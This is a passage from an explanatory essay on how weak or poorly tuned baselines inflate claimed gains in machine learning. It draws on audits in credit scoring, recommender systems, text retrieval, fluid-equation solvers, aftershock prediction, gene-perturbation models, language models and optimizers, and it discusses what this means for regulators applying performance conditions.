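American discrimination law has a close parallel. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains that a firm may defend a model that selects fewer people from one group by showing that the model serves a legitimate business need. The firm can still lose if the plaintiff offers an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), defendants have had little incentive to look for such alternatives, and plaintiffs have been poorly placed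 to find them.

Laufer and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. They also argue that the difficulty is unlikely to be prohibitive in practice, and in some of their tests, randomly generated alternatives reduced the disparity without reducing usefulness. Their work also gives critics a reason for caution, because someone who already has the data can almost always build a model that beats a given benchmark on them, if only by memorising the answers. An outsider who claims to have found an equally accurate rival model therefore needs to test it on fresh data, or at least use a model too simple to have memorised much.

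Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a weaker substitute for proof. The developer repeatedly trains models with the same randomised procedure, and their method gives an upper limit, valid with high probability, on the average gain from training one more. In their tests on credit and housing data, each new model after about the sixtieth added only hundredths of a percent. They suggest that researchers could use the method to convince a referee that they had searched enough for a strong baseline. However, the guarantee covers only the procedure that the developer fixed in advance, so it can hold even when the baseline is weak, for example because the procedure trains only tiny decision trees.

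### The Rashomon-set argument

There is a theoretical reason to expect that a good interpretable model exists even before anyone has found one. The Rashomon set is the set of models that fit the data about equally well, such as all those with error within one percentage point of the lowest. Rudin argues that this set is often large when data are limited, because there is too little evidence to determine which of many different models is right. A large and varied set probably includes at least one interpretable model.

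*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a simple, accurate model provably exists. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains the idea geometrically. It assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance *δ*, where distance measures how much two models differ. Any ball of radius *δ* that fits inside the Rashomon set, the set of models about as accurate as the best complex one, then contains a simple model. If four such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models.

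A 2018 contest supports the argument. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. The organisers did not expect any interpretable model to be accurate enough, so they did not ask for one. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well as opaque ones on the data, and that one won a prize.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a rule of thumb for spotting such cases. If several different kinds of algorithm score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large. A regulator could easily ask for these scores. But if the developer tunes only its favourite algorithm, neglecting the others as it might neglect a baseline, the others will score worse and the set will look small.

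The argument also assumes, as *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states, that the data are noisy enough and that simple models can closely imitate complex ones. Loan default data probably meet the first condition, since defaults depend partly on events that no application form records. Even if both conditions hold, people may not be able to follow the simple model, because "simple" has a mathematical meaning here, such as a polynomial of lower degree.

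An interpretable model that performs "about equally well" can still lose under a rule that accepts any lead. If the theory implies that such a model scores within 0.01 of the best, an opaque model that leads it by 0.005 still passes. The argument therefore works best with a rule that requires a margin at least as wide as the tolerance that defines the Rashomon set. It gives a regulator grounds to doubt a large reported gap, but does not supply a model to replace the developer's.

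### The cost of banning complex models

If regulators banned opaque models, developers would have no comparison to game. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) works out when such a ban does more harm than good. In the paper's model, a lender wants to use one prediction function, *f*, while the regulator would prefer another, *g*, perhaps because the regulator worries more about recessions.

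Under a ban, the lender may use only a linear formula with a few variables, which the regulator can read and fully control. The alternative is to allow any model but impose conditions on a simple summary of it, made by fitting a linear formula to the model's predictions. The lender then decides everything that the summary leaves out. When the two sides disagree about the right predictions, the regulator does better by allowing complex models if

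unexplained part of (*f* − *g*) < unexplained part of *g*

Each unexplained part is the smallest mean squared error that a linear formula with the permitted variables can achieve. A ban is therefore better only if such formulas leave a larger error when approximating the disagreement than when approximating the regulator's own ideal model. This can happen if the disagreement is large and complicated, or if a simple formula already gives the regulator nearly everything it wants. If the two sides agree on the right predictions and differ only over which borrowers matter most, a ban harms both.

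Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 credit files. The lender's complex model, which combined many decision trees and used 518 variables, had a mean squared error of 0.0934. Its simple model's error was 0.1103, which is 18% higher. When the regulator imposed conditions on a summary aimed at differences between groups, the complex model's error rose to 0.1031, still below the simple model's. The gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants fell from 4.5 percentage points to almost zero.

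The simple model in these figures is a linear regression on five variables. That choice follows from the paper's theory, in which the regulator can take in only a few variables, so it is not a sign of gaming. But the result measures the loss from banning everything more complicated than a five-variable regression. A carefully built scorecard with 20 variables might close much of the gap, and in the FICO contest, which also concerned credit, there was no gap. The case against banning opaque models therefore also depends partly on how strong the baseline is.

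### Whether firms have done this

There appears to be no documented case of a firm weakening a baseline to satisfy a performance condition. The risk is inferred from the incentives and from similar cases elsewhere, such as Reiter's student, who tuned his own algorithm but not the ones he compared it with. Researchers have measured a related problem in clinical trials, though it concerns how patients are assigned to groups rather than the choice of comparator. Di Tillio and colleagues cite a 1995 analysis which found that reported treatment effects were about 40% larger in trials that did not properly hide from investigators which group the next patient would join.

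The lack of cases is weak evidence that firms behave well. Few institutions apply such a condition, and banks rarely publish the models they rejected, so a weakened baseline could easily go unnoticed.

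## Choosing a rival and a test that favour the new model

Most of the measured evidence on weak baselines comes from research papers. Researchers face a milder version of the incentive that a performance condition creates, because a paper is easier to publish if its new method wins. Several teams have rerun the comparisons in such papers and found some poorly tuned rival methods, along with problems that tuning could not have fixed. Some researchers had left out the strongest simple method, compared speeds at different levels of accuracy, or tested on data that happened to suit the new method.

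### Leaving out the simple method

Recommender systems suggest films, books or products that a user may like. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that used deep learning for this task. They could get working code and at least one dataset for only 7 of the papers, and counted the rest as not reproducible. They then compared the seven reproducible methods with simple ones, trying 35 settings for each simple method. Most of the simple methods recommend items that similar users chose, or items similar to those the user already chose. Six of the seven deep learning methods often performed worse than the simple ones.

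The original paper on one neural recommendation method did not compare it with an almost trivial rival, recommending the most popular items to everyone. On data from Epinions, a product review site, the neural method put the right item among its top five suggestions 42% of the time, while recommending the most popular items succeeded 54% of the time.

The results don't cover the 11 papers that the team could not reproduce. A follow-up with more methods, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found the same pattern, with simple methods able to outperform 11 of the 12 reproducible neural ones.

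The omitted rival can also be the option of doing nothing. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, examined 28 papers on methods that pick out the most useful input variables before a model is trained. Only six reported the obvious comparison, with a model that uses all the variables. In those six, the new methods beat that model on about three quarters of the datasets on average, so a win could not be assumed.

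In medicine, the simple method may need to be specific to the patient. DeMasi and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of algorithms that monitor people's mood, for example from phone data, and found that about 77% did not compare the algorithm with the patient's own average. Suppose one patient usually rates her mood at 8 out of 10 and another at 3. An algorithm that always predicts 8 for the first and 3 for the second will look accurate compared with one that predicts the group average of 5.5 for everybody. But a doctor couldn't use it to see when either patient is getting worse, which is the purpose of monitoring. Comparing the algorithm with each patient's own average would reveal this problem.

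### Outdated rivals

In text retrieval (finding the documents that answer a query), complaints about old baselines go back to at least 2009. That year, Armstrong and colleagues surveyed a decade of papers from the main conferences and journals and found no evidence that the technology had improved in that time. Lin (2018) recounts in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* that they put much of the blame on weak baselines. Each paper reported a gain over a baseline that earlier papers had already beaten.

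Lin suspected that neural networks had revived the problem, and took two new papers as examples. Both used a standard collection of news articles from 2004. The score was average precision, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the list. For comparison, Lin used BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain. Lin combined it with query expansion, which adds informative words from the first results to the query and searches again.

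The first paper's best network scored 0.297, against 0.287 for the paper's own version of query expansion. Lin's tuned version also scored 0.297, though the network stayed slightly ahead on a second score. The second paper left out query expansion. Its best network scored 0.272 and its strongest baseline 0.250, while BM25 with query expansion reached at least 0.296. An entry in the original 2004 competition had scored higher still, at 0.333.

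Two hand-picked papers can't show how common the problem was, and Lin did not claim they could. The second paper had also used this collection mainly for context. The technical verdict soon went out of date. Google released BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of general text, in late 2018. Within about a year, retrieval systems built on it were beating well-tuned older methods, and Lin published a recantation. The criticism of the two comparisons still holds, but it did not show that neural retrieval could not work.

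A weak method can also become the standard that later papers have to beat. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that several recent papers used a neural recommender from 2017 as a state-of-the-art baseline. Simple methods beat it on one dataset, and on another it scored 0.549 against 0.559 for a linear method. A paper that compared its new network only with the 2017 recommender could report a real improvement and still score below the linear method.

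A rival's age is a poor guide to its strength. In *Can AI be Easy?*, Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026) tested search methods on 20 randomly selected optimisation problems from software engineering, such as finding the fastest configuration of a program. With its original default settings, simulated annealing, a search method from 1983, matched or beat more elaborate local search methods. They limit their claims to problems with tabular data and do not expect the same result for vision, speech or text generation.

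### Comparing speed at unequal accuracy

Researchers sometimes claim that a new model is faster rather than more accurate. For example, engineers predict how air or water will flow by solving partial differential equations, which relate changes in quantities such as pressure across space and time. Standard solvers divide space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Neural networks can often produce an approximate answer quickly.

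Suppose a standard solver takes 100 seconds to produce an answer with an error of 0.1%, and a network takes 2 seconds to produce one with an error of 5%. The network seems 50 times faster, but its answer is less accurate. If the solver can reach the same 5% error in 1 second on a coarser grid, it is 100 times faster than it was at 0.1% error, and twice as fast as the network.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, therefore set two rules for a fair comparison:

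1. Compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
2. Compare the new method with an efficient standard method for that particular equation.

They searched for every paper that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and that compared its speed with that of a standard method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning did better. Sixty of the 76, or 79%, broke at least one rule. According to their table, 41 broke the first and 25 the second, including six that broke both. Another two were doubtful, and 14 had a strong baseline. Papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains, so a very large speed-up was a warning sign of a weak baseline.

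McGreivy and Hakim judged the strength of each baseline themselves, though they gave a paper the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. They reran ten of the comparisons with a better baseline, and the standard method won seven. One claimed speed-up fell from a factor of a thousand to a factor of seven when they replaced the baseline solver, which used a 64-by-64 grid, with a different kind of solver on a 7-by-7 grid. Another network had been a thousand times faster than its original baseline but was ten times slower than the better one. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited papers on fairly simple problems, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

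Researchers can often break the second rule without any bad intent. The best solver depends on the equation and the details of the problem, and McGreivy and Hakim say that even experienced specialists find it hard to predict which will be fastest. One paper solved a one-dimensional problem with software meant for two-dimensional ones. The first rule is easier to follow, because researchers only need to run the solver they already have on a coarser grid.

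### Choosing the data and the score

A strong rival can still lose if the developer picks a test that favours the new model. For one of the recommender papers that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reran, the authors had published the exact division of their film ratings into training and test data. On that division, the new method found 50% more of the relevant films than the best simple rival. The paper described the division as random, but the test ratings were concentrated on a few films far more than a random division would produce. When the team used random divisions, the new method found 18.4% of the relevant films in its top 20 suggestions, compared with 29.1% for the best simple rival and 18.5% for a method that recommends the most popular films. The team asked the authors about the test set and received no explanation.

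Another paper measured success on lists of 50 to 300 suggestions, far longer than such studies usually test. At 50 suggestions, a simple method that combined users' choices with descriptions of the items consistently beat the new method. The new method did better only on lists of 100 or more, and only on two of the datasets. The paper gave no reason for using such long lists.

The seventh reproducible recommender, Mult-VAE, was the only one to beat all the simple rivals. Against SLIM, a linear method from 2011, its lead depended on the score. Recall is the share of relevant items that appear anywhere in the list, while NDCG gives more credit to relevant items near the top. On ratings from Netflix, the results were:

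| Score | List length | SLIM | Mult-VAE | Lead of Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 20 | 0.2551 | 0.2626 | 0.0075 |
| Recall | 100 | 0.5289 | 0.5476 | 0.0187 |
| NDCG | 20 | 0.2473 | 0.2448 | −0.0025 |
| NDCG | 50 | 0.3196 | 0.3192 | −0.0004 |
| NDCG | 100 | 0.3745 | 0.3756 | 0.0011 |

The original paper reported recall at 20 and 50 and NDCG at 100, and Mult-VAE leads on all three. These are normal metrics and may not have been chosen to favour Mult-VAE, but a company that shows customers 20 suggestions and cares about their order would do slightly better with SLIM.

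Authors can also choose whether to report a comparison at all, and McGreivy and Hakim measured this. They randomly sampled 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a kind of equation solver that specialists know to be slower than standard methods. Only 8% of these papers compared the solver's speed or use of computing resources with a standard method's in the abstract, and 12% did so anywhere. Among the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 80% said so in the abstract. The two groups studied similar equations, so the most likely reason for the difference is that authors report speed when it favours their method.

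Feature selection offers a longer view. Ebiele and colleagues calculated a win rate for each paper: the percentage of its datasets on which the new method beat every rival. The average was 78% across the 25 papers for which they could calculate it. Papers with more datasets and more rivals had lower rates, and the average fell over time:

| Period | Average number of datasets | Average number of rivals | Average win rate |
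|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s and 2000s | 3.4 | 2.6 | 100% |
| 2010s | 6.9 | 2.9 | 75.7% |
| 2020s | 11.0 | 7.7 | 68.5% |

Part of this fall is expected, because the new methods had more rivals to beat. If a new method is only as good as each of *k* rivals, its chance of coming first on a dataset is 1 / (*k* + 1). This falls from about 28% with 2.6 rivals to about 11% with 7.7, so a falling win rate doesn't prove that the earlier authors had picked easy rivals. More strikingly, new methods still came first on more than two thirds of datasets against almost eight rivals. They may have been much better, but Ebiele and colleagues note that the results are more mixed when independent researchers test such methods.

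Ebiele and colleagues also calculated the win rates somewhat generously, using each paper's most favourable configuration and counting a win if any of its new methods came first. The numbers of datasets, rivals and new methods together explained only a third of the variation between papers. The researchers mention other possible influences, including the kind of data and the fact that older methods become harder to improve on as a field matures.

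### The aftershock network

In August 2018, *Nature* published *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, in which DeVries, Viégas and colleagues at Harvard, Google and the University of Connecticut tried to predict where aftershocks would happen. They divided the rock around 118 large earthquakes into cubes with 5-kilometre sides and calculated how each earthquake had changed the stress in every cube. A neural network with 13,451 adjustable numbers then estimated whether a cube would contain an aftershock within a year.

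On earthquakes excluded from its training data, the network had an AUC of 0.849. The comparator in the abstract, Coulomb failure stress change, scored 0.583. It measures whether an earthquake has pushed nearby faults closer to slipping, and DeVries and colleagues describe it as perhaps the most widely used criterion, though a disputed one. They calculated four versions of it and used the best for each earthquake model, which slightly favoured the comparator. *Nature*'s news service announced that artificial intelligence "nails" the prediction of aftershocks.

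However, a figure in the same paper included two much stronger comparators: the largest change in shear stress, the kind that makes rock slide sideways, and the von Mises criterion, an engineering formula for when a material gives way. Both had an AUC of about 0.847. The network beat Coulomb stress by 0.266 but these two measures by less than 0.002. According to *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019), the same researchers had already reported an AUC of about 0.85 for such measures in 2017.

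Mignan and Broccardo replaced the whole network with a logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single artificial neuron. If *x* is one stress measure, such as the sum of the absolute stress changes, the model is

probability of an aftershock = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* log₁₀ *x*))

The formula has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, and its AUC was 0.85. It ranks the cubes in the same order as the stress measure, so the two must have the same AUC. In this respect, the reply restated what the original figure had shown but made the comparison hard to overlook.

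Their second model did not use stress at all. It used the distance *r* from the cube to the rupture and the average distance *d* by which the fault had slipped, both in metres:

probability of an aftershock = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d*

For a fault that slipped by 1 metre, a cube 10 kilometres away scores 0.71 and a cube 50 kilometres away scores 0.33. These scores are useful for ranking cubes but are far too high as probabilities, because the training data contained equal numbers of cubes with and without aftershocks. In the test data, only about 5% of the cubes that scored above 0.5 had an aftershock.

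| Predictor | Numbers fitted to the data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Coulomb failure stress change | None | 0.583 |
| Largest change in shear stress | None | 0.847 |
| Neural network | 13,451 | 0.849 |
| Logistic regression on one stress measure | 2 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

*Nature* published a version of the reply in October 2019 as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*. Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019) records the response of Brendan Meade, who co-wrote the 2018 paper. He said the reply contained nothing new, because the 2018 paper had already reported that a simpler model could closely approximate the network. Meade had a point, since the abstract says that three simple stress measures each explain more than 98% of the variation in the network's predictions, and the researchers presented the network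 as a way to discover which physical quantities matter. But the abstract does not say that these measures predict aftershocks as well as the network does. A regulator who applied a performance condition to the abstract would have approved a model with 13,451 adjustable numbers when one with three did at least as well.

Coulomb stress may also have been a weaker comparator than it needed to be. In *Forecasting aftershocks*, Mignan (2019) suggests that it might score about 0.85 too if the calculation assumed that the earthquake had released all the stress in the region, though he calls this speculation. Synced also reports a separate complaint from Rajiv Shah, a data scientist who believed that information from the test data had leaked into training. *Nature* declined to publish a correction. A leak would have inflated the network's score, which is a different problem from choosing a comparator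 that is easy to beat.

Researchers have since compared neural networks with ETAS, a stronger standard method, on the related task of forecasting sequences of earthquakes. ETAS assumes that every earthquake temporarily raises the chance of more. In *EarthquakeNPP*, Stockman and Lawson (2024) criticised an earlier set of tests for leaking data and for omitting both the region's largest earthquake sequence and the models that seismologists use. In their own tests, none of five neural models beat ETAS.

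Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, gave a neural network the output of ETAS, a strong baseline, as one of its inputs. On an Italian sequence from 2016 and 2017, this combination predicted the timing of earthquakes better than either ETAS or a purely neural model, provided that it could also learn from smaller earthquakes. It was not consistently better at predicting earthquake size.

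### Predicting the effects of changing genes

Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a gene in a cell and measure how thousands of other genes respond. Predicting these responses accurately would save many experiments. Several groups have built foundation models to do this. These are large networks trained on data from millions of cells and then adapted to particular tasks.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models. The first task was to predict what happens when researchers activate two genes at once. The models could learn from 100 experiments on single genes and 62 on pairs, and the test consisted of 62 other pairs. The main baseline simply added up the two separate effects:

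activity after changing A and B = activity after changing A + activity after changing B − normal activity

If changing gene A raises a third gene's activity from 5 to 6 on a logarithmic scale, and changing gene B raises it from 5 to 5.5, the baseline predicts that changing both will raise it to 6.5. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the baseline.

Addition can't predict interactions, because an interaction is a joint effect that differs from the sum, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested those separately. No model identified interactions better than a baseline that always predicts normal activity. They also tested some of the models on single genes missing from the training data. None consistently beat a linear model or the average response to the genes in training.

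These models' developers had published their own comparisons, but some of the rivals they chose were unsuited to the task. One was CPA, a deep learning model not designed to predict the effects of unseen genes. Another was a linear model that appears to have predicted no change for any unseen gene.

An audit can also be unfair to the complex model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly ran the deep models with default settings and stopped adapting them after three days. As a safeguard, they asked the models' developers to check the code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made the model perform worse, so the published results use the original code. The audit is also limited because all four datasets came from cancer cells.

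Defenders of deep learning have challenged the scores used to compare models. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* tests whether 13 scores can clearly separate predictions known to be good from uninformative ones on 14 datasets. Some common scores, including mean squared error, often could not. On the scores that passed, deep models beat the average, the linear model and the prediction of no change, but they beat the additive model only in some cases.

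The objection is reasonable because most genes barely respond to a given change, so random noise in thousands of unaffected genes can hide a good prediction for the few that do respond. *Diversity by Design* (2025) also warns against scores that reward a model for predicting the average. But in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (2025), Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze point out that scoring only the genes that responded most leaves out the unaffected ones. A model would then not be penalised for wrongly predicting changes in hundreds of unaffected genes.

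Two benchmarks from 2026 leave open whether complex models perform better than simple ones. In *VCBench*, simple reference models were still among the best on some scores for gene pairs where neither gene had appeared in training. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics*, one model was best at predicting which genes respond and another at capturing the broader shift across all genes, but all the models did only modestly well on the largest dataset. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, recommends choosing the score to suit the intended use. Someone looking for drug targets may care most about the few genes that respond strongly, while someone checking for side effects also needs to know which genes stay the same.

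### How far the findings carry over

The audits do not measure how common weak baselines are across machine learning, because researchers tend to audit fields where they already suspect a problem, and the samples are seldom random. The 79% figure applies to papers about fluid equations, up to April 2023, that claimed better performance. Nobody has audited the comparisons that banks make between a scorecard and a network, where the rate could be higher or lower.

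A technique that improves a strong system may not improve a weaker one by as much, although reviewers often assume it will. The technique may fix a fault that only the strong system has, or may depend on that system's other parts. Suppose a bank's network already uses long transaction histories, and a better way of summarising them raises its AUC by 0.02. A scorecard that contains no transaction data would gain nothing from the technique, although it is the weaker model and has more room to improve.

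It is also unsafe to assume that a technique that improves a weak baseline will improve a strong one. Lin cites work on text retrieval in which such techniques did little for a strong baseline and sometimes made it worse. Two baselines with the same score may fail on different cases, so strength can't be measured on a single scale. To find out where a lead comes from, the developer has to change one thing at a time. If the bank's network beats the scorecard but also has transaction data that the scorecard lacks, the lead may come mostly from the data, so the bank should first give the scorecard a few variables built from those data.

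## Tuning the new model more than its rival

A developer can pick a strong rival and a fair test and still create a lead by tuning the new model more. Trying more configurations raises a method's best score, even if the method has no advantage over its rival.

### How extra tries create a lead

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of their configurations follow the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation *s*. A developer who tries one configuration at random gets the mean score on average. The best of 10 tries is on average about 1.54*s* above the mean, the best of 50 about 2.25*s*, and the best of 100 about 2.51*s*. If *s* is one percentage point and the developer tries 100 configurations of the new model but only one of the baseline, the extra tuning alone gives the new model an average reported lead of about 2.5 points.

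The first few tries matter most, so the false lead shrinks quickly once the baseline gets some tuning:

| Tries for the new model | Tries for the baseline | Average false lead, if *s* is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.51 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.26 |

Real tuning is less regular than this. Scores often have a ceiling, so extra tries help less, and tuning programs that use the results of earlier tries may find a good configuration sooner than random search would.

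Testing on fresh data removes only the part of the false lead that comes from luck on the validation set. Some configurations really are better, and their advantage carries over to new cases. Suppose real differences account for 64% of the variance in scores and luck for the other 36%. On average, the top-scoring configuration's lead over the mean divides in the same proportion, so 1.6 points of its 2.5-point lead are real and 0.9 are luck.

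If the developer selects on the validation set and reports the test score, that score excludes the luck in the selection, and the false lead is 1.6 points. Selecting on the test set itself raises the false lead to the full 2.5 points. In the earlier split of a reported gap, 1.6 of these points are the comparator's shortfall, 0.9 are optimism, and none are a real gap.

Two runs of a network with identical hyperparameters can score differently because they start from different random values. The trained model from a lucky run may still do well on the test set, but anyone who retrains the network from new starting values should expect to lose the advantage.

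### A score for every budget

Because the best score depends on the number of tries, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting a curve instead of a single figure. The curve gives the validation score that a developer can expect from the best of *n* random configurations, for every *n* up to the number actually tried. They estimate each point as

expected best of *n* = sum over observed scores *v* of *v* × [*P*(score ≤ *v*)ⁿ − *P*(score < *v*)ⁿ]

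Each *P* is a share of the scores the developer has already recorded, so the curve needs no extra training. The bracket is the probability that the best of *n* tries is exactly *v*, which happens when every try scores *v* or lower but not all score below *v*. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) gives the same quantity as an integral for continuous scores. For a normal distribution, the integral gives the figures 1.54, 2.25 and 2.51.

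If four configurations score 70, 72, 74 and 80, the expected score from one try is their mean, 74. For two tries, the probabilities that the best score is 70, 72, 74 or 80 are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, which gives an expected best of 76. For four tries the formula gives about 78, not 80, because it allows the same configuration to be drawn more than once, so the curve slightly underestimates the best score from trying different configurations.

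Dodge and colleagues compared a logistic regression on word counts with a convolutional neural network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words. Both models sorted sentences into five classes from very negative to very positive. After 50 random configurations of each model, the best network had a validation accuracy of 40.5% and the best regression 39.8%. But with fewer than 10 configurations each, the regression had the higher expected validation accuracy.

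The result also depends on how the developer measures the budget. Training the network once took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, while training the regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, so a developer could try 250 settings for the regression in the time needed to try 10 for the network. Past experience may also have already narrowed the range of sensible settings for the older model, which complicates the comparison. Dodge and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple way to make such a comparison fair, and ask researchers to report what they did.

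### Old methods that overtook new ones

By 2017, newer networks had apparently overtaken the LSTM, a 1997 design that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what came before. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retuned the LSTM and two of its successors, the recurrent highway network and a design found by automated search. They tuned each model automatically, running about 1,500 trials for one LSTM.

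The score was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. A perplexity of 60 is as bad as guessing among 60 equally likely words. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, models of roughly equal size scored as follows:

| Design | Earlier published result | After retuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
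| Design found by a program | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The highway network went from leading the LSTM by 3.6 to trailing it by 3.9. Melis and colleagues think the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a model. They could not rule out that their own setup favoured LSTMs. Luck is unlikely to explain the reversal, since they retrained the best models with different starting values and judged a difference of 1.0 to be reliable.

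Part of the LSTM's improvement came from design changes, such as extra connections between layers, so the table overstates the effect of hyperparameters alone. That effect is easier to isolate on a second dataset, Wikitext-2, where a small one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 83.2 with hyperparameters tuned for Penn Treebank and 69.1 with hyperparameters tuned for Wikitext-2. On a third dataset, which tests character prediction, the LSTM and the highway network scored almost the same. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), an independent study, also found that a well-tuned standard LSTM beat more complex designs on Penn Treebank.

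Research on recommender systems had a similar problem, in addition to the missing simple methods described earlier. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) examined five years of papers on predicting film ratings in the MovieLens 10M dataset. The papers reported large gains over matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the lists match. The reported error was 0.8197 for one version, Bayesian matrix factorisation, and 0.7634 for the best new method.

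When Rendle and colleagues ran the Bayesian version themselves, its error was 0.7633, so the new method no longer had a lead. They then added the time of each rating and information about who had watched which films, which reduced the error to 0.7485. Researchers had known these techniques for almost a decade.

Two of the original papers had reported errors of 0.8256 and 0.803 for essentially the same kind of matrix factorisation, which was a warning sign. The difference, about 0.023, is larger than the 0.018 by which the best method of 2017 improved on a leading one from 2013. Significance tests did not reveal the problem, because a badly configured method can produce nearly the same bad score every time. One paper reported a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for its poor Bayesian baseline.

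Counting trials might not have revealed the weak baseline either, because a developer can give both models 100 trials and still tune the baseline poorly. Rendle and colleagues suspect that researchers often search incomplete ranges and leave some important choices out of the search, such as whether to shuffle the training data or subtract the average rating first. A researcher who runs the method only as a baseline may miss choices that an experienced user makes automatically.

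Rendle and colleagues contrast these papers with the Netflix Prize, a contest that ended in 2009. The prize rewarded low error by any method, so contestants gradually cut the error of plain matrix factorisation from about 0.93 to about 0.90, measured on slightly different test data. Outside such contests, researchers get little credit for a better result from an old method.

### New methods that kept part of their lead

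Retuning does not always remove the advantage. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a search with one photo finds others of the same thing. Many papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training rule from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) compared 14 training options on the same network, with 50 rounds of tuning for each.

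On a dataset of bird photos, the 2006 rule scored highest on the measure that earlier papers had used, with the closest match showing the same species for 68.1% of photos. On photos of cars it scored 81.8%, while the best newer rule scored 85.5%. On photos of products the scores were 73.1% and 76.2%. Newer rules led by three to four points on two of the three datasets, far less than the papers had claimed.

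Musgrave and colleagues found that some of the low baseline figures seem to come from a single 2016 paper on another method. That paper's implementation of one classic rule used only a small fraction of the available image pairs, and its implementation of another set an important hyperparameter to 1 when the best value is about 0.1. Most later papers copied the low figures instead of running the old rules. Most papers also had no validation set and tuned on the test set.

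Some of the gains came from the network rather than the training rule. The method in one widely cited 2017 paper started from a network that scored 48.7% on the bird photos before any further training, while the competing results came from a network that scored 41.1%.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce realistic images by training against a second network that detects fakes. The study tested 100 random configurations of each version on four datasets. With enough tuning, most versions could reach similar scores, and a worse version could beat a better one if it was tuned much more. The study found no evidence that any version consistently outperformed the non-saturating GAN, an early version.

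Their results are more compatible with real differences than that conclusion suggests. The score measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. On photos of celebrities, the best version scored 30.0 and the non-saturating GAN 55.0. Another version, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, though by only 0.1 on one of them. Lucic and colleagues also picked the best models by comparing their output with test images, which makes all the best scores somewhat optimistic.

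### Faster training or a slow baseline

The latest large dispute of this kind concerns optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. Most developers of language models have used the optimizer AdamW. Papers on rival optimizers have claimed that these train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, which would save a great deal of money.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that several papers proposing new optimizers had compared them with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. That speedup is as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers.

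Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten rivals one hyperparameter at a time, repeating the process until no change helped. They defined the speed-up as

speed-up = training data that AdamW needs to reach a given error / training data that the rival needs

Wen and colleagues measured no speed-up above 1.4 for any rival optimizer. On models with 1.2 billion parameters, the speed-up of the best rivals fell to about 1.1, and they no longer improved the average score on standard tests of language ability. The paper that introduced the Soap optimizer had tuned its baseline separately, and the speed-up it claimed, 1.4, was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

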